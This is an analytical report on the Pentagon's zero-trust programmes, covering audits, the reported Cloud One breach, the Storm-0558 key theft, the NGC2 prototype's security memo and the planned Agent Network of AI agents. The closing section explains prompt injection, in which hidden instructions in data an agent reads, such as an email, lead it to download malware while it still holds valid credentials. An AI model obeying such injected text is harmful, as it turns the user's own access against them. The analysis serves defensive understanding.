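The wider programme is less advanced than Flank Speed. In the April 2025 audit, the inspector general found that the Pentagon had generally done what Congress asked, except for the missing policies for weapons and other special systems. The auditors also examined 11 of the 45 plans that Pentagon organisations were supposed to write for their own move to zero trust, and found that only seven of those 11 contained everything the law required.

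Three of the other four organisations had been relying on other organisations. The accounting service was waiting to see what the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, would offer. The legal services agency sent no plan because DISA hosts its systems. The National Guard Bureau thought the Army and Air Force plans would cover it, and submitted an incomplete plan 107 days late. The fourth organisation, Defense Media Activity, did not know what equipment it had. An intruder could exploit any of these gaps, especially the last, because a policy engine cannot check the condition of a device that nobody has recorded.

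DISA's own product, Thunderdome, covered 85 of the 91 target activities in January 2025. DISA expected it to be fully operational by fiscal 2027, so its customers will have little time to adapt if it is late.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, looked at a different group, the Pentagon's 24 major business programmes. Its *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline. These programmes handle matters such as health care, finance and logistics. They are not command systems, but they matter to a commander because an enemy could learn a lot about a coming operation from logistics records. GAO based its count on a questionnaire that the programme offices filled in, while the inspector general's auditors read plans. Neither audit tested the defences by attacking them, so the two give a fair idea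 of the paperwork but little evidence of how well the defences work.

Statements by the armed services suggest that the deadline will be tight. The Navy as a whole aims to reach the target level in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, which leaves it no margin. The Department of the Air Force CIO's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* listed "governance bottlenecks and undefined criteria for completion" among the obstacles. The lack of defined criteria is a problem for a programme whose progress is measured by completed activities. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described an AI tool meant to speed up the work.

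Running a zero-trust network is also difficult once the equipment is in place. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, called it "non-trivial" in November 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that he warned a headquarters could not use such a complex system properly without trained staff. Stanton also wanted to automate changes to network settings, because human operators would be too slow against AI-assisted attacks. He thought this would be unsafe until the Pentagon had simplified its networks, since one automatic change can have effects far from where it was made.

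Stanton, who is responsible for defending SIPRNet, gave an example of how zero trust might work in a command system. A corps commander in battle might accept data from a risky source because it is immediately useful. Stanton would allow this within the corps's own part of the network, but data going back to the rest of SIPRNet would first have to pass through a security device. This would stop one commander's decision from endangering everyone else, provided that the device can detect the threat.

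### One identity system for people and devices

The Pentagon wants one system that policy engines in all the armed services can use to identify who or what is making a request. Such a system issues and checks credentials, and records each person's attributes, such as clearance, job and unit. It also has to cover devices, servers and programs, which the Pentagon calls "non-person entities".

DISA itself says the existing system has serious faults. Its user directories are fragmented. A connecting service called FedHub lets users reach systems outside their own branch of the armed forces, but with "severe latency". The older authorisation methods also cannot evaluate a person's attributes at each request.

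An Army officer who moves to a joint headquarters may need a Navy file. The Navy's policy engine must then use another service's records to confirm that the officer exists, has the right clearance and now holds a job that requires the file. If the records arrive late, the officer waits or borrows a colleague's account, which defeats the purpose of the check. If they are out of date, the engine may refuse someone who needs access or admit someone who has left the job. The dynamic policy that Rose and colleagues recommend depends on keeping such records current.

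In 2025 the Pentagon gave DISA until September 2027 to provide a common identity system for information up to Secret. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA began looking on 6 November 2026 for a company to build a prototype of a new version at impact levels 5 and 6. Companies had until 30 November to submit proposals. That left DISA ten months to choose one, test the prototype and move users across, which it wants to do without unscheduled interruptions to dependent systems. If the common system is late, organisations could still complete many of the 91 activities with their own identity systems, but the problems between services would remain.

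A common system would also be an attractive target, because an intruder who took control of it could pose as almost any officer or device, and policy engines throughout the Pentagon would accept the false identity. DISA therefore has to protect its administrators' accounts even more carefully than the administrator accounts of a single cloud.

The DoD CIO's list of activities provides for local equipment to check identities when a field headquarters loses its connection, while the central system keeps overall control. But the two activities that cover this for users' identities are at the advanced level, so organisations have until fiscal 2032 to complete them.

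## The reported breach of the Air Force's Cloud One

On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Bernstein describes Cloud One as having a zero-trust architecture. One of Reuters's sources said the hackers had reached the control plane, from which administrators set everyone else's permissions. If the source is right, they got into the part of the system on which all its other checks depend.

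### What is known about the breach

Cloud One began in 2017 and combines computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Scores of Air Force applications run on it, including pay and maintenance systems. Two others matter directly to commanders. Cloud-Based Command and Control combines North American air-defence radar feeds with other data. With the other, the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System, the Air Force keeps track of its munitions at more than 200 sites.

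Reuters based its story, reprinted by AsiaOne as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), on five anonymous people, not all of whom addressed every claim. *Hackers Breach U.S. Air Force Cloud One Platform* (Nightbridge, 2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the intrusion to NBC News without giving details. An Associated Press (AP) report, published by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), cited another anonymous person, who called the breach a minor nuisance.

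| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Hackers breached Cloud One | Three people to Reuters, one official to NBC News, one person to AP |
| Staff found the intrusion in the past month or so, during upgrade work | Two people to Reuters |
| The hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane | One person to Reuters |
| Investigators called in Cyber Command to assess the damage | One person to Reuters |
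| The Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One | Three people to Reuters |
| Some users lost their administrator rights | One person to Reuters |
| The hackers got in during early 2026 | One person to AP |
| No classified or mission-critical systems suffered | One person to AP |
| Who the hackers were, which flaw they used and whether they took data | Nobody |

No named official has confirmed any of this. The Air Force told Reuters that it does not comment on the security of specific systems, and it was still giving the same answer on 4 December, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). Ryan McArthur, an official in the Pentagon chief information officer's office, also declined to comment, but told Military Times that the reporting was "based on leaked information that shouldn't have gone out". His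 remark suggests that the reporting had some basis, though it doesn't confirm any particular detail.

If the dates given to Reuters and AP are both right, the hackers were inside Cloud One for more than six months before anyone noticed. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told DefenseScoop that defenders should detect such an intrusion "in minutes, let alone days". He has long criticised the Air Force for neglecting the continuous monitoring he had asked for, so he is not a neutral witness, but six months would be a poor result by anyone's standard. Responsibility may be hard to assign because Leidos took over the platform from another contractor, SAIC, in May.

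The AP source's reassurance is hard to reconcile with the disruption that followed the discovery. Air Force staff could not update applications already running on Cloud One, just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Reuters did not report who had blocked the updates. The most likely explanation is that the defenders blocked them, because administrators who no longer trust the control plane can't safely use it to install anything. In a command system, a similar freeze could leave known flaws unpatched during a battle, even if the hackers did nothing more.

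"Mission-critical" may also be a narrow category. Taylar Rajic of CSIS pointed out that personnel and logistics data are valuable to an enemy too. She also asked how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers could reach this data so easily. The breach gives little evidence about that, since an attacker would have to enter a classified network by a different route.

Cloud One's managers had written in 2023 that they had a "100 per cent success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempted intrusions. That figure can include only the attempts that defenders noticed.

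### Why the control plane matters

Even in a zero-trust network, the policy engine depends on trust in the identity service that authenticates users, the records it uses and the administrators who write its rules.

In the earlier example, an officer requests a target file on a tablet and the policy engine weighs five kinds of evidence. An intruder with full control of the control plane could alter all five. The intruder could add a new application to the approved list, create an account with an intelligence officer's privileges, register a laptop as the unit's property, lower the file's requirements to a simple password, and switch off the threat warnings. The policy engine would then correctly apply its own rules, approve the intruder's request, and record it as routine.

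According to *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Rees, 2026), a cloud's control plane typically manages permissions, network rules, software updates, encryption keys and log settings. An intruder who can stop the logs can hide what happens next, which makes the intrusion especially hard to investigate. One of Reuters' sources compared the control plane to a universal remote, with which the hackers could in theory have checked the status of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts. It is unclear whether they did. The source did not specify how much access the hackers gained, which could range from reading a few settings to holding every administrator's powers.

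Rose and colleagues anticipated much of this in NIST's zero-trust guide. The first of the seven threats they list is subversion of the decision process. They warn that an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and that a compromised policy administrator could open a path for a device that should have none. They recommend monitoring these components closely, and logging and auditing every change to their configuration.

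Another threat on the list is disruption. Because every connection needs approval, an attacker who cuts users off from the policy engine can stop an organisation's work without breaking into anything else. Running copies of the engine in several places helps against this, but each copy also needs protection. An intruder could also use the tool that stores the access policies to learn which accounts are most worth stealing, so Rose and colleagues want it to have the strictest access rules.

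The list also includes stolen credentials. Least privilege limits what an intruder can do with a supply clerk's account, but it is much less effective when the account belongs to an administrator, because administrators must be able to change other people's access.

### The stolen Microsoft key

Far more is known about an attack on Microsoft's identity service in 2023. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558 and links them to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, reported on the attack in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

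When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, an identity service checks who they are and issues a token, a short digital statement of their identity, signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can create a token in any user's name with a valid signature.

Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft should have retired it by 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process contributed to an outage, and it had no automated process in place. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens let it work for employers' accounts too. The hackers never had to log in, so neither passwords nor a second login factor protected the accounts.

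In May and June 2023 the hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The accounts were unclassified, but an ambassador's unclassified email can still reveal a government's plans.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in mid-June, when an alert its analysts had written for unusual mailbox access went off. The alert depended on detailed logs that Microsoft then supplied only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence, so many other victims could not have noticed the intrusion in the same way. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

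A forged token in a command system could do more harm than exposing email. An intruder posing as a targeting officer might approve a strike, and the records would attribute the approval to that officer. The policy engine could catch some forgeries by also checking the device and whether the request fits the requester's usual behaviour, as zero trust recommends. This works only if the forger does not also control the source of the evidence about the device.

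### Is every breach a policy failure?

John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", was asked about such failures at a conference in December 2026 and told Military Times that when a system described as zero trust fails, there has been "a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not referring specifically to Cloud One. He also complained that many people treat zero trust as a checklist when it is a strategy. Kindervag works for Illumio, which sells zero-trust products, but his argument should still be answered on its merits.

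Policy failure explains part of the Microsoft case, because a key stayed in use for years after its retirement date. But the faulty check on the mail service was a programming error, and so was the flaw in Cloud One if Reuters' source is right. Kindervag could reply that a good policy would have kept the faulty software away from anything important, but a defender of zero trust could say this after any breach. If "policy" covers every avoidable mistake, no breach can count as evidence against zero trust, because every breach is taken as proof that someone applied it wrongly.

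His remark is still useful advice for investigators, who should look for the rule that let the intruder through, but it is not evidence that zero trust works.

An intrusion alone would not refute zero trust either, because its designers assume that attackers will get in. A testable claim might be that an intruder who takes over one ordinary account, device or application will reach fewer resources, and be noticed sooner, than on a similar network with only perimeter defences. Testers would have to write down the controls, the starting point and the measure of success beforehand, so that nobody could explain away a failure by redefining "policy". They might, for example, give a red team the same clerk's password on two copies of a planning network, one with each kind of defence, and count how often it reached the target database within a week. If the red team succeeded equally often on both,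 the claim would have failed that test.

Attacks on the control plane need a separate security claim, because showing that a clerk's access is limited does not show that an administrator's is. A reasonable claim would be that an intruder who takes over one administrator's account cannot, with that account alone, change the access policy or erase the evidence of trying. Many systems would probably fail to meet this standard.

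The Air Force has not published the facts outsiders would need to judge Cloud One by either claim: where the hackers started, which controls were working, how far they got and when the first alert went off. If they moved from an ordinary application to the control plane, the breach would be strong evidence against Cloud One's version of zero trust. If they attacked the control plane's own software directly, it would be more relevant to the second claim. The Cyber Safety Review Board established many of these facts for Storm-0558, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, and it is unclear who would write a comparable public report now.

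### Protecting the control plane

One protection is a separate network for administration. Administrators use dedicated computers, without email or web browsing, to reach a control plane that ordinary users and applications cannot contact, so a malicious attachment opened by a clerk has no direct route to it. The separation can't be complete, because the administrators' changes have to reach the applications, and a flaw in the connecting software could let an intruder move from the applications to the control plane. Putting the whole system on a closed network would reduce the number of people able to attempt this.

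Dangerous changes can also require approval from two people. For example, one administrator might propose a new account with full powers, and a second would have to approve it from a different device before the system created it. This protects against a stolen account or a single disloyal employee, but not against an intruder who finds a flaw that bypasses the approval step. It can also delay urgent repairs when the second person is unavailable. Organisations often keep an emergency account for such cases, which needs its own alarm because it would be valuable to an intruder.

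The keys that sign tokens can be protected by a hardware security module, a device that stores a secret key and signs data on request but is designed never to release the key. If Microsoft had kept the 2016 key in such a device, Storm-0558 would have found it much harder to steal the key and forge tokens elsewhere. Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into hardware and automated their replacement. An intruder who takes over the server that sends requests to the module can still get false tokens signed, but only until the defenders remove the intruder, whereas a copied key works until its owner cancels it.

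Finally, the logs should be out of the administrators' reach. The control plane can immediately send each record to a separate system, run by different people, that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. A data diode suits this well because the records only need to travel one way. An intruder could still stop new records from leaving, so the people running the separate system should treat an unexpected gap as a warning. They also have to review the records they receive. The State Department detected Storm-0558 through its logs because its analysts had decided in advance what would look wrong.

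Defenders also need good logs to recover from an attack. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that "you can't really recover if you don't even know that you've been attacked". Defenders who have lost a control plane to hackers usually need to rebuild it from a copy of its settings made before the intrusion. If hackers did enter Cloud One in early 2026, a copy from that summer could restore any accounts they had created.

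## The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype

In September 2025, an Army official warned that an enemy could get into the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) and stay there undetected. NGC2 was still an early prototype at the time, whereas Cloud One had been in use for years before its reported breach. Unlike an office cloud, NGC2 is meant to be used by soldiers at the front, where jamming can cut a tablet off from the policy engine that should be checking its requests.

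### The system and its makers

The Army's older command systems each handle one function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace, and exchange data poorly. NGC2 gives all these functions a common source of data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers in NGC2. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer provides computers and storage, in the cloud and outside it. The data layer holds the shared information, which soldiers use through the programs in the application layer.

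In July 2025 the Army awarded Anduril and its partners $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Anduril makes drones and military software, and its partners included Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Lockheed Martin soon received a separate agreement to build another version for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

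AI tools in NGC2 organise and analyse the shared data, and some applications also use AI. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, has described AI-driven modelling tools that help the Army "think through challenges", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*. The Army has said little publicly about which models it uses or how it checks their output. Since these tools work from the shared data, an intruder could change their output by altering that data, without tampering with the models.

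### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo seven weeks after the Army announced the contract. He was also the prototype's authorising official, responsible for deciding whether the Army could accept the risk of running it. Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, obtained the memo first. The fullest account is a Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg republished as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

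Chiulli's first finding was that any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or task. This broke the zero-trust rules of least privilege and separate permission for each resource. Like the airport in Rose and colleagues' comparison, NGC2 had no further checks after the entrance. An intruder with one private's login could have read the whole division's plans and positions. If any of the applications directed artillery, the intruder might also have been able to use them.

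The system also kept none of the records of user activity that zero trust requires. Without them, an intruder could have copied files for weeks, and investigators could not have worked out afterwards which plans the enemy had seen. The State Department detected Storm-0558 through its mailbox logs, but NGC2's defenders would have had no comparable logs to search.

The third finding was that the platform was running outside companies' applications whose security the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 potential flaws to assess. Automated scans often raise false alarms, and nobody yet knew which of these flaws an attacker could use. Zero trust requires an organisation to monitor the condition of everything it owns, and the Pentagon's list of zero-trust activities includes approving programs and recording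 their components. An attacker could have used a flaw in a minor application, perhaps one for tracking supplies, to get into the platform.

The faults were more dangerous together than separately. An intruder could get in through a weak application, reach everything else because access was not limited, and go unnoticed because there were no logs. This probably explains why Chiulli rated the system "very high risk" and warned of "persistent undetectable access". According to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli's memo suggested that the cause was "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

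### The replies and the repairs

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". This may be true and is consistent with Chiulli's figures, which concerned other companies' applications, but it does not address the findings on access and logging, which applied to the system as a whole.

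Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as evidence that the Army's security process worked. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes him as saying that the process helped the Army and the vendor sort the flaws by urgency and "put mitigations in place". How long the fixes took is less certain. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, reports that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work.

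Neither the Army nor Anduril appears to have published a list showing which repair closed which finding. A mitigation can also stop short of a repair, for example by keeping a faulty application off the network until its maker corrects it. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior officer for networks, still described access based on each user's attributes as a goal. "We really want to achieve that," he said, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He was talking about the Army's data in general, but Chiulli had criticised the lack of this kind of control.

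Field trials continued in the meantime. Anduril said it had a working prototype in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract, which would put the test around mid-September. At Fort Carson in Colorado, soldiers used the new software to fire 26 live missions with howitzers, alongside crews using the older method. Anduril wrote that one team struggled with delays while the other fired "digitally in seconds". The exercise supports the claim that NGC2 is fast, but it does not show whether the Army had limited users' access or switched on logging before it connected the software to live guns.

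### From one division to whole corps

The Army tested NGC2 about once a month until March 2026. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a version of the 2026 defence bill would withhold half the programme's funds until Congress had enough proof that the system worked.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the common data layer, which is built around Anduril's Lattice software. Palantir remains a partner, and its Foundry software is part of the layer. Lockheed is now helping to install Anduril's version in the 25th Infantry Division, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. A single data layer lets engineers fix a flaw for all units at once, but an attacker can exploit that flaw against any of them until it is fixed.

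The largest test came in July, when about 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), they also reported fairly frequent connection problems and overheating equipment, and some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

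Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) gives the best public account of NGC2's security at that point, when the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that scanning continues afterwards. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command had assessed NGC2's defences during the previous year's tests and given its findings to the developers. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it while staff investigated, though Axios did not report what they found.

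These measures address the third finding, and the isolated application suggests that the Army now monitors at least its software. There is less public evidence on the first two findings. Officials spoke of "layered security controls", but did not say whether a supply clerk can still open an artillery plan or whether the system records each user's actions. Cyber Command's assessments might answer both questions, but the Army has not published their results.

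The Army is expanding its use of NGC2 anyway. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported in September that the Texas-based corps was the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under a new fielding process. The Army then awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, quotes Anduril on the difficulty of that job, since I Corps has units thousands of miles apart across the Pacific and expects "disrupted and intermittent communications". Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported that nine companies will share $93.6 million over a year to build more applications. The Army's reviewers will therefore have more outside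 code to check than Chiulli did.

### When the policy engine is out of reach

A company under attack may need its map most when the enemy is jamming its radios. If access to the map depends on a distant policy engine, the jamming also locks the soldiers out of it.

The Army appears to have tested this problem late. In an evaluation cited by GAO, Army testers judged the radios and links resilient during an exercise in January and February 2026 but noted that the exercise had not stressed them fully. They left several subjects to future events, including a review of the system's vulnerabilities and how the data layer and the cloud work together over degraded links. A U.S. Army account of the exercises in May mentions electromagnetic attacks, and in July some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Some also kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use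 their tablets.

Parts of NGC2's infrastructure can work without the cloud, so some data should remain available to a unit that loses its link. The public descriptions do not cover how such a unit decides who may see that data. The main options are stored permissions, a local policy engine and an emergency override, which can be combined.

### Stored permissions and a captured tablet

The simplest option is to cache the policy engine's decisions. While the link works, the engine gives the tablet a signed permission with an expiry time. If the link fails, the tablet and any nearby server accept that permission until it expires. However, the permission rests on old evidence, and the engine cannot cancel it until the link returns.

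Suppose each tablet in a company has a 24-hour permission that renews whenever the link works. The last renewal comes at 08:00, just before the enemy starts jamming. At 14:00 the enemy captures a vehicle and an unlocked tablet. Headquarters hears of the loss at 14:30 and cancels the permission, but the tablet never receives the message. The enemy can use the tablet until 08:00 the next morning, 18 hours after capturing it.

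The captors can immediately read whatever is stored on the tablet. The positions of friendly vehicles will be out of date within an hour or two, but an order for an attack at dawn stays useful all night. If the company has a local server within radio range, the captors can also request new files from it, because the tablet's permission will still appear valid. Even when the jamming stops, they can keep the tablet in a metal box to block the cancellation. They might also try to set its clock back, so the expiry time has to depend on a clock that the user cannot change.

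A shorter permission would reduce this risk but could lock out the rest of the company. The table assumes that the jamming lasts until 20:00.

| Permission lasts | Captors can use the tablet for | Other soldiers lose access for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | No time | 8 hours |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | No time |
| 24 hours | 18 hours | No time |

Twelve hours would have been a better choice than 24 here, but nobody can know how long the jamming will last. A more practical rule would set different times for different data. Soldiers might keep the map of their own area for 24 hours and the next day's orders for only four. The system would then have to distinguish between users and between files. In the prototype that Chiulli described, a captured tablet could have opened anything on the local server.

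How soldiers log in also affects this risk. Ellis told Axios that an early version made troops type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once. The change was sensible, since people who cannot use a security measure will find a way round it. But it also makes a tablet more likely to be unlocked when the enemy captures it, and the background checks then have to detect that someone else is using it.

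### Local policy engines

A unit can instead carry its own policy engine, for example on a server in a command vehicle. A sergeant could then report the captured tablet over a short-range radio, and the local engine would refuse the tablet's next request to the server. The captors would still have the files stored on the tablet but couldn't get more from the server.

*Zero Trust at Sea*, by Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan of the US Naval Academy, develops this idea for ships, whose satellite links fail because of weather, jamming or the ship's own mast. The paper adapts a design originally made for the Marine Corps. It divides the ship into zones, such as the bridge and the engine room, each with its own policy engine, policy administrator and enforcement points. If battle damage splits the ship's network in two, each part can go on checking requests. A command node under the captain's control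 has authority over the zones. In the Army, battalions could serve as the zones and the division headquarters as the command node.

Croteau and colleagues identify two problems that get worse the longer the isolation lasts. Credentials go out of date as people change jobs and devices miss updates, and local rules diverge from central ones (policy drift). For example, headquarters might withdraw an officer's access at 10:00 because of a security investigation, and at 11:00 the officer's isolated battalion, unaware of this, might put the officer in charge of targeting. When the link returns, headquarters' engine denies the officer access and the battalion's engine grants it. The safer rule is probably for the withdrawal to prevail until a person has reviewed the conflict, although this could remove a battalion's targeting officer in the middle of a battle.

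The enemy can also capture a local engine. Whoever controls it can approve requests, much as an intruder in a cloud's control plane could. The Army can limit the damage by having other units' engines reject its decisions, so that a captured battalion server gives access only to that battalion's files. But units under attack often need their neighbours' data, and stricter limits reduce how much of it they can get.

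Battle also changes what counts as normal behaviour. Croteau and colleagues suggest writing the first version of the policy by watching ordinary work for a long time, then generally blocking anything not seen before. But a unit that has lost its commander and half its vehicles will do many things that nobody saw in training. To address this, Croteau and colleagues suggest writing separate policies for different situations and combining the evidence into a score, so that one failed check does not decide whether access is granted. A soldier whose gloves prevent a fingerprint scan could still get in with a recognised device and a PIN.

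### Emergency override

No policy written in advance can cover every emergency. In the naval design, a local engine can give a junior technician the powers of an emergency responder to make critical repairs. The captain can also issue a temporary override, for example to let a manufacturer's engineer repair the engine controls remotely when the policy would normally forbid it.

Croteau and colleagues reject the obvious alternative, a physical switch that turns off the checks, because hijackers could use it too. They would have the crew retreat to a protected room and control the ship from there, but they accept that hijackers might then hurt people to make the crew unlock the system. An enemy who overran a headquarters could likewise force an officer to issue an override. If the normal checks are slow, officers will also start using the override routinely, which will make real misuse hard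 to detect.

A reasonable override would therefore give access only to what the emergency requires, expire within an hour or so and leave a record that the unit cannot erase. It should also alert the next headquarters as soon as the link returns. A captor could still do harm during that hour, and a commander has to weigh that risk against the harm of leaving a unit unable to see its own map.

The naval design has not been built. Croteau and colleagues applied it to four hypothetical cases, using a real container ship as the model, and recommend building it in simulation next. No one has yet measured how often it would lock out authorised users or admit unauthorised ones.

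### Fielding first or securing first

Army leaders defend their pace by arguing that delay is also dangerous. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said after the July exercise that the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). If NGC2 lets a division fire in seconds where the old method takes minutes, a year spent on security reviews could lead to more deaths in a war that starts during that year. Ellis told Axios that building the whole system first and then taking it apart to scan it "would take forever".

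Trials with soldiers also improve security. A laboratory might have approved the long passwords, and troops would then have left their tablets unlocked or shared logins. The memo came out of early testing, when the prototype served a small part of one division. The U.S. Army has since listed Chiulli as its acting chief information officer, so his bluntness did not end his career.

But the Army didn't need a desert exercise to discover the memo's main findings. A tester who logged in as a private and tried to open a general's files would have found the first one in minutes. Security controls are also harder to add later, because every application and data feed added in the meantime has to be changed to suit them. The Navy built Flank Speed from scratch partly to avoid that work.

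The lack of logs is the strongest argument against leaving all security repairs until later. A software update can close the hole an intruder used, but it may not remove the intruder, who may have created another way in. There is no public evidence that anyone broke into NGC2 in 2025. But if the system kept no records of its users then, the Army would have had trouble detecting a break-in, and later versions may have carried over accounts and settings from that period.

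The Army can avoid much of this conflict by deciding which faults it can fix later. Unfinished software is acceptable in a trial with made-up data, where an intruder would learn little. Before the software handles real secrets or live weapons, it needs limits on each user's access, logs that users cannot alter and a way to isolate a bad application. With those in place, developers can fix many lesser flaws while soldiers use the system, because an intruder who exploits one will reach less and leave traces.

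Someone other than the developers should confirm that these controls work before each large expansion. The Pentagon has made this harder by cutting its independent testing staff. The Army's programme also lacks a firm timetable for scheduling such checks. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that it had no detailed schedule or estimate of the full cost. The next large expansion is I Corps, which wants NGC2 across its units by the end of fiscal 2027, when the Pentagon's zero-trust deadline also falls. The corps's commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said in October that the pace would depend on "resources available" (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). A funding delay would at least give testers time to jam the links and check how much access a captured tablet would give an enemy.

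## Agent Network and AI agents as users of the network

Through a project called Agent Network, the Pentagon plans to have AI agents working continuously inside its intelligence and operational systems. An enemy who captures one of NGC2's tablets can make requests in its owner's name until someone cancels the permission. The enemy may not have to capture anything to misuse an AI agent, because the agent already holds valid credentials and what it does next depends partly on the text it reads, some of which the enemy may have written.

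### What the Pentagon announced

Perez reported that the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026. It is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's AI strategy. The Pentagon's AI office runs it with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), the project builds on Palantir's work for Maven. Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans, supplies software that coordinates the agents.

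The agents are supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. Officials said the project would start with decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will appear. They also want to offer agents through one common network, so that units do not each build their own.

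The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to commanders. This rules out an agent that orders a strike, but it is less clear what it rules out earlier in the process. If an agent reduces 200 detections to three options, it has done most of the selecting before the commander sees anything. The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether an agent may edit a target list, redirect a drone or message another unit, and the harm an enemy could do through an agent depends on such permissions.

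As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a command using Agent Network in operations. Computing power may be one obstacle, since agents that read continuously need a lot of it. Harper reported that in September Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

Army Cyber Command has also "mapped out" a whole network-defence team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents and letting people build their own. The official thought governing them all would be nearly impossible.

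Eight weeks before the launch, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain had published much more cautious advice, with Australia leading the work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The NSA, a Pentagon agency that took part, stated that the guidance covered the defence sector (NSA, 2026). The guidance is only advice, and the Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network rigorously. But targeting is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, and the Pentagon has not publicly explained why the project should be an exception.

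### Valid credentials and hostile text

Prompt injection hides instructions in data that a model reads. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The agencies give the example of an email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. Such attacks have worked in published tests, although success rates vary widely with the agent and the tester's method.

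Zero trust does little against prompt injection because, apart from threat warnings, the policy engine considers only who is requesting access, with what equipment, and to what. After an injection, the agent still has the same account, runs on the same approved server, and requests files it is allowed to open.

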